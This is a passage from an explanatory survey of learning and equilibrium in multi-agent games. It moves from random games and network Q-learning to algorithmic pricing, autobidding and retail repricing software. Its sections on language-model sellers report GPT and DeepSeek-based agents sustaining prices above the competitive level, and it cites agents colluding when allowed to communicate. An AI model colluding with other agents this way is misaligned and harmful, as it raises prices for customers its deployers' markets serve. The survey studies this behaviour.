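Johnston and colleagues also report, from a companion paper, a different result for games where the number of agents stays fixed while the number of actions grows. Among such games with a pure equilibrium, the fraction that are connected stays below one even in the limit. Pangallo and colleagues found cycles to be dominant in this kind of game.

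Connectivity does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. A planner who controlled the order in which agents update could steer them to any pure equilibrium. Without a planner, the equilibrium they reach depends on the learning rule. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Newton and Sawa, which shows that in typical large games, different learning rules under which agents occasionally make mistakes favor equilibria with different levels of welfare.

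### Computing equilibria in random games

A computer can often find an equilibrium of a random game even when learning agents do not. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved in 2007 that a large two-agent game with independent random payoffs very probably has an equilibrium in which each agent uses at most two actions. With 50 actions each, there are only about 1.5 million ways to choose two actions for each agent, and each is easy to test. Galla and Farmer's games with unrelated payoffs are of this type, so the chaos they found there does not mean equilibria are hard to compute.

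*Smoothed analysis*, a compromise between worst-case and random games, starts from the worst game and adds a little random noise to every payoff. It helps to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming works well in practice despite its poor worst-case performance. For Nash equilibria, however, Chen, Deng and Teng proved that no algorithm is fast on all such two-agent games unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems quickly. Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein extended this result in 2020 to noise whose size does not shrink as the game grows. A small random change in payoffs therefore does not eliminate the hard games, although they are rare among fully random games.

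### How much exploration a network needs

In the games of Sanders and colleagues, every agent affects every other. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies polymatrix games, where agents interact only with their neighbors on a network. The agents use *Q-learning*, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and plays each action with probability proportional to e^(estimate/T), where T is the exploration rate. T has the same effect as α/β in experience-weighted attraction.

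Hussain and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of Q-learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ · σ · d,

where d is the largest number of neighbors that any agent has. The number σ measures how far the game on a link is from zero-sum. It is the norm of the table that adds the two agents' payoffs together, so it is 0 for a zero-sum game, where any positive exploration rate is enough. For Shapley's game with three numbers, σ is 2.

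If agents play Shapley's game on a ring, each has two neighbors, so an exploration rate above 2 is enough for convergence with any number of agents. If 15 agents are all linked to one another, the bound rises to 14. When every linked pair plays the same game, a sharper version of the theorem lowers the bound to about 3.7 for 15 agents in a star. In simulations of two games, the exploration rate needed for convergence did not depend on the number of agents in a ring but grew in proportion to it in a fully linked network.

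Part of this growth arises because the model sums an agent's payoffs over its links, so an agent with 14 neighbors can earn seven times as much as one with two. As a share of the maximum payoff, the bound is the same in both networks. If each agent instead received its average payoff per link, adding links would not raise the bound.

Exploration has a cost, because agents sometimes play actions they know to be worse. Hussain and colleagues give an exact formula for how much an agent could gain by choosing its best action every time. It is

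T · Σ xⱼ ln(x_max / xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the probability of action j and x_max is the probability of the agent's most likely action. An agent that plays all its actions equally often could gain nothing. This is what happens in Shapley's game and in the other main test game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, because choosing uniformly is a Nash equilibrium in both. These two games therefore show when learning becomes stable but not what stability costs elsewhere.

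To bring agents closer to a Nash equilibrium, Hussain and colleagues propose that a coordinator lower the exploration rate of whichever agent has the most to gain, and stop lowering rates when play no longer settles. They tested this on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, and it generally worked. If the agents came from different developers, those developers would have to let the coordinator set their agents' exploration rates.

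Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied networks in which each pair of agents is linked with probability q. An agent among N has q(N − 1) neighbors on average, and this average largely determines how much exploration is sufficient for learning to converge. In simulations of the rock-paper-scissors variant with q = 0.05, an exploration rate below 2 was enough for more than 150 agents, who had seven or eight neighbors each on average. With q = 0.75, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents, who had about 18 neighbors each.

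The theorem's bound is more conservative than the simulation results. As printed, the theorem omits a factor for the size of the payoffs that appears in the lemma used to prove it. With that factor included, the bound for 150 agents and q = 0.05 is about 4.9 for a guarantee that holds in at least 95% of random networks. Leonte and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations where payoffs differed from link to link, which their theorem does not cover.

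A developer who controls how agents are connected may find it practical to stabilise them by limiting the number of links. This may be impossible in an open market, where one price can affect everyone.

### Why deployed agents may behave differently

Random payoff tables lack the regularity of most real interactions. In Sanders and colleagues' games, the payoffs from any two combinations of actions are independent, as if a seller's profit at a price of $10.00 had nothing to do with its profit at $10.01. People also design auctions and protocols to produce particular outcomes. Potential games, which suit congestion problems, are extremely rare among the random games that Johnston and colleagues study.

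Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with the ecologist Robert May's work on random ecosystems. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, but many real ones have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones in some important way. Whether real games differ from random ones in a similar way is an open question.

The learning rules may be unrealistic too. Galla and Farmer note that experiments with people suggest α/β is about 0.03, which could put human learners in or near the chaotic range. But those experiments used games with only a few actions, and the estimates varied widely. A language-model agent that adapts by keeping notes, or changes only when its developer retrains it, may not follow any of the rules in these studies.

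Galla and Farmer also found that payoffs in chaotic games alternate between calm periods and bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets. Many other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real markets are chaotic for the same reason.

Structure in a game does not always make learning more stable. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove that a large, diverse population can behave chaotically even when its members' interests are strongly aligned. The chaos destabilises the socially best equilibria and leaves every agent worse off.

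## Experiments with trained agents and records of deployed ones

Price competition is a good test of learning agents because economists can calculate the equilibrium price in advance and compare it with the prices the agents reach. Prices may never settle, as often happened in the random games, or they may settle at a level that benefits the sellers and harms their customers. A guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium would not prevent the second outcome.

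### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed a simulated market that later experiments have reused. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply, and both choose a price in every period. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

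The others buy from seller 2 or buy nothing. This gives the following profits per 100 potential customers:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If the sellers meet only once, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 1.47, the competitive price. A company that owned both products would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. Two separate sellers can't sustain 1.92 in a single period, because either could raise its profit to 41 by cutting its price to 1.66.

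Repeating the game changes this, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If seller 2 responds to any price cut by charging 1.47 forever, seller 1 gains about 7 once from a cut and loses more than 11 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the monopoly price is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning algorithm with a memory of one period. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, p) of the discounted profit from charging p when s was the last pair of prices. With 15 allowed prices, there are 225 possible pairs and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the algorithm updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged:

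new Q(s, p) = 0.85 · old Q(s, p) + 0.15 · [profit + 0.95 · (highest Q in the next state)].

In each period, the algorithm charges either a random price or the price with the highest estimate. The chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 periods but falls below 2% after a million.

The main experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees that this will happen, but it did in nearly all sessions. The profit gain in the table is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price:

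| How play ended | Share of sessions | Share of these in Nash equilibrium | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64% | 67% | 86% |
| Two-period cycle | 24% | 29% | 85% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 2.5% | 79% |

The sellers' strategies therefore settled even in the one-third of sessions where their prices kept cycling. The researchers tested each pair of final strategies with the earlier best-response check, which by Zhu and Lin's theorem also covers deviations that use a longer memory. Both sellers were best-responding in about half of all sessions. On average, a seller lost only 0.2% of its payoff by not best-responding, so most of the other sessions were close to equilibrium.

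A second test shows that sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one period, then let both strategies run. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded with about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers without memory, which can't punish a price cut, ended up close to the competitive price.

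Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The average profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Doubts about the Q-learning result

These sellers learn very slowly. When their experimentation declined somewhat faster, sessions took 850,000 periods on average. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites a report that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 16 years. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) adds that such experiments judge the sellers only by their final behavior, which makes exploration a "costless pre-game", whereas a real company would lose money on all those random prices.

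The learned strategies also depend on the particular rival. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) tested trained sellers outside the environment where they had learned, and collusion consistently broke down. Collusion could survive when sellers responded only to their own past prices, because they learned simpler patterns less specific to one rival. A pair of strategies can therefore pass the equilibrium check even if neither works against any other rival.

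Bichler and colleagues studied bandit algorithms, which are simpler and which they consider more realistic for online shops. These algorithms learn only from the profit at the price they charged. Many are *mean-based*, meaning they almost never choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. Bichler and colleagues proved that mean-based sellers converge to the competitive price or close to it in several standard markets.

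In the two-seller market, if neither seller ever charges more than 1.92, a price of 1.66 earns more than any higher price, whatever the other seller does. Mean-based sellers therefore abandon prices above 1.66. Then 1.55 earns more than any higher price that remains, so the limit falls to 1.55, then 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.47. The same process eliminates very low prices, starting with the lowest.

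In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, high prices persisted only when a small number of sellers all used Q-learning or all used the same version of UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB chooses the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit and makes no random choices, so two identical copies with the same data choose the same price. Each copy then records a profit of 33.8 at a price of 1.92 and 22.3 at 1.47, but never observes the 41 it would earn by undercutting the other. The high price persists because of this mistake, without any threat of punishment. When the sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the competitive level.

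### Language-model sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each seller saw the prices and its own results for the last 100 periods, as well as notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

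Fish and colleagues compared two prompts with 21 runs each. The "profit prompt" included an instruction to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" included a reminder that a seller who prices below the competitor typically sells more. Over the last 50 periods, sellers with the undercutting prompt charged an average of 1.69, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Sellers with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price.

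The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, with an average price of 1.79. It also held when demand varied randomly and when products differed in quality. In first-price auctions, though, the outcome depended almost entirely on the prompt. Two bidders kept about 11.5% of the item's value as profit when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

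To test whether the sellers' written reasoning affected their prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the seller's notes. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore contributes to high prices.

It is less clear that the high prices are an equilibrium. Fish and colleagues estimated how strongly each seller reacts to the other rather than calculating best responses, which would be very hard for a language model. When one seller cuts its price by 0.10, the other's next price falls by about 0.01 with the profit prompt and about 0.002 with the undercutting prompt.

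If the estimates are accurate, these reactions are too weak to deter price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one switches permanently to 1.66. The estimates for the profit prompt imply that the other would eventually lower its price by only about 0.05, and the seller that cut its price would earn about 39 instead of 33.8. The sellers might react more sharply to a large cut than the estimates suggest. If they don't, a rival that optimises its price could exploit them, whereas it could gain almost nothing by exploiting Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers. The runs are too short to show whether the sellers would eventually learn that such a cut is profitable.

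Language models can also collude without raising prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choose how much of several goods to sell, and they divide the market.

### When the sellers differ

Two copies of the same model with the same prompt are unusually likely to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They prompted "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" sellers to maximise it over a short one.

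| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
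| Five patient | 3% |

Differences in patience, data and algorithm reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though prices took much longer to converge. A regulator therefore can't assume that every kind of difference among sellers protects customers.

The jump to 36% with three sellers partly reflects how the increase is measured, because three sellers have more room to raise prices than two. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers took longer to coordinate than two, and that five never sustained collusion within the experiment.

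The two groups of researchers disagree about whether prompts can make sellers less patient. Keppo and colleagues' myopic sellers priced competitively. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The new prompt still asked for profits "over many periods", and the sellers' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even to play it down, may make a model consider it more. A company that wants competitive behavior would have to test its exact wording.

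Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, with similar results, and found that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion also affected its behavior. Neither group let the sellers communicate directly. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models could do so and used this to collude.

### Regret and high prices

If language-model agents had low regret, the theorems on no-regret learning would apply to them, and their average play would approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tests whether they do in online decision problems and repeated games, and reports that the regret of pre-trained models can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so their average regret does not vanish. It also proposes a method for training models to reduce regret directly.

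Low regret would rule out some of the collusion above. A seller that charges 1.92 while its rival also charges 1.92 could have earned about 7.2 more per period by charging 1.66, if the rival's prices had stayed the same. Its regret reaches about 2,200 over 300 periods, and a no-regret learner could not let its regret keep growing at that rate indefinitely.

But a company might not want a no-regret seller, because it may earn less. In the same calculation, two sellers that always charge 1.47 have no regret and earn 22.3 each, while the two with high regret earn 33.8. Collusion depends on how a rival reacts to a lower price, and regret does not take that reaction into account, so high regret may be a warning sign for a regulator.

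### Shared resources

Agents that share a resource need to cooperate to preserve it, although cooperation in a market harms outsiders. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents harvest a renewable resource, much like the agents in the fishery. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups fail to preserve the resource.

The cause of a collapse can't be identified from the collapse alone. In the fishery, permanent heavy fishing is an equilibrium, so agents that exhaust the stock may each be doing the best they can given what the others do. They may also have misjudged how quickly the stock recovers, in which case better information would help. *Draining the Energy Commons* therefore compares agents that share an energy supply with two calculated benchmarks. One is a planner acting for the whole group, which tests whether the agents could have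 sustained the resource. The other is open access, where each agent pursues its own interest and gives more or less weight to later service.

The paper treats the agents' overuse as a failure of coordination. It also argues that such tests should specify the environment, because a model that cooperates to preserve one resource may exhaust another.

### Sawtooth bids in early search advertising

Deployed agents can also fail to settle. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) draws on every bid in 1,000 of the busiest markets run by the search-advertising company Overture between June 2002 and June 2003. Advertisers bid for positions next to the search results and paid the amount they had bid for each click. Many used software that raised a bid by one cent whenever this won a higher position and lowered it whenever a smaller bid would keep the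 same position.

Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, and the minimum bid is $0.05. Once the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top position with $0.61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to $0.05 and keeps second place for less. The second then drops to $0.06, and they outbid each other a cent at a time until they reach $0.61 again. Plotted over time, the bids form a sawtooth. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most of the time.

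During the cycle, with two bidders, the advertiser that values the top position most holds it only about half the time. If there were only one position to sell, the search engine would earn an average of about $0.33 a click over the cycle, compared with $0.60 in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bidder's bid.

Actual losses were harder to measure because the researchers could see bids but not what a click was worth to each advertiser. They used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as a minimum estimate of that value. They calculated what the search engine would have earned if each advertiser had paid for the harm its presence did to the others, a rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, revenue would have been at least 7% higher. Across all keywords, estimated revenue was about a third lower than actual revenue,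 but this does not show that the cycles helped the search engine, because the values are minimum estimates.

Yahoo, which had bought Overture, and Google later adopted rules based on second-price auctions. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search terms about every seven minutes. The median time before it changed was still only 14 minutes on each search engine. Some markets changed much less often, and the top advertisement for "car rent" on Yahoo stayed in place for a median of almost 12 days. The data contain rankings but no bids, and Google's rankings also depended on how often people clicked, so not every change was a strategic move.

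### What modern bidding software could do

Advertisers now commonly give their software a target return on spending, and the software adjusts their bids to meet it. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study from Google, finds that such bidders need not converge to an equilibrium of the auction. Their bids can have two resting points, repeat the same cycle forever, or combine several cycles without ever exactly repeating.

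Feedback between bidders helps explain the first two of these. When one bidder raises its bids, a competitor pays more per sale, misses its target and has to bid less. If two bidders affect each other this way, whichever gets ahead pushes the other down and can then bid even more, so there can be two resting points. Three bidders can instead form a ring, where A competes with B, B with C, and C with A. When A bids more, B bids less, so C can bid more, which forces A to bid less. Each rise eventually reverses itself, and the bids keep oscillating if the responses are strong and slow enough. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that Paes Leme and colleagues linked their bidders to a genetic circuit with the same kind of loop, in which genes switch one another off in turn.

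Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that groups of these bidders can imitate a computer's logic gates. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* shows that these groups can behave chaotically, even when they adjust continuously rather than in steps. It is not yet known whether they can reproduce the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos that appeared earlier in a test of multiplicative weights.

These results rule out a general guarantee that bidders of this type will reach a stable outcome, even though each follows a simple rule. But researchers constructed the markets to produce a particular behavior, so the results do not show how often real advertising markets behave this way. An outside researcher would find that hard to check without the platform's data.

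### Repricing software in online shops

Automated sellers in online retail can produce endless price cycles and high prices at the same time. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examined e-commerce sellers before and after they adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. On average, sellers cut their own prices by 17% when they started using it, and market prices fell by almost 10%, which initially benefited customers.

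Software companies then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product, customers buy from the cheaper one, and the sellers take turns undercutting each other by $1. If neither resets, the price falls to cost. But if one seller jumps back to $20 whenever undercutting would take it below $15, the other follows with $19 and the undercutting starts again. The lowest price on offer then averages about $16.67, although the sellers have agreed to nothing and the price never settles.

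In the field data, a resetting strategy eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4% in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. A model in which sellers choose among a limited set of software strategies fits the price cycles better than the classic economic theory does. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. A regulator who looked only for stable high prices would miss the harm from these cycles.

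Cycling was relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using such software. The study examined strategies that people designed and sold, so it does not show that learning algorithms discover them on their own.

### Petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) is a policy article based on that research. Keppo and colleagues report that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs learned to avoid undercutting one another, and it matches the laboratory finding that mixing algorithms tends to lower prices. It is hard to explain if the software only helps each station predict demand, since a station should then benefit whatever its neighbors do.

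The evidence is still indirect. Calvano and colleagues point out that companies typically do not disclose the details of their pricing software. Researchers can see from posted prices that margins rose, but unless they can run the software, they can't force a price cut and watch the response, which was the most informative test of the Q-learning sellers. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, so researchers have to separate its effect from whatever led stations to adopt it.

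No comparable field evidence exists yet for language-model sellers. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deployments were too recent to have produced large-scale public data, although Delta Airlines had announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares.

### The 2010 flash crash

According to Hammond and colleagues, the flash crash of May 2010 was a brief disturbance that high-frequency traders made worse. It was neither a lasting cycle nor a stable bad outcome, so a proof that the traders' algorithms would eventually settle would have given little protection during the 15 minutes of the crash.

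A single crash also doesn't show whether the traders were out of equilibrium. Checking whether a firm made its best response requires knowing what its rivals' software would have done if the firm had held back, and trading records contain only what each firm did.
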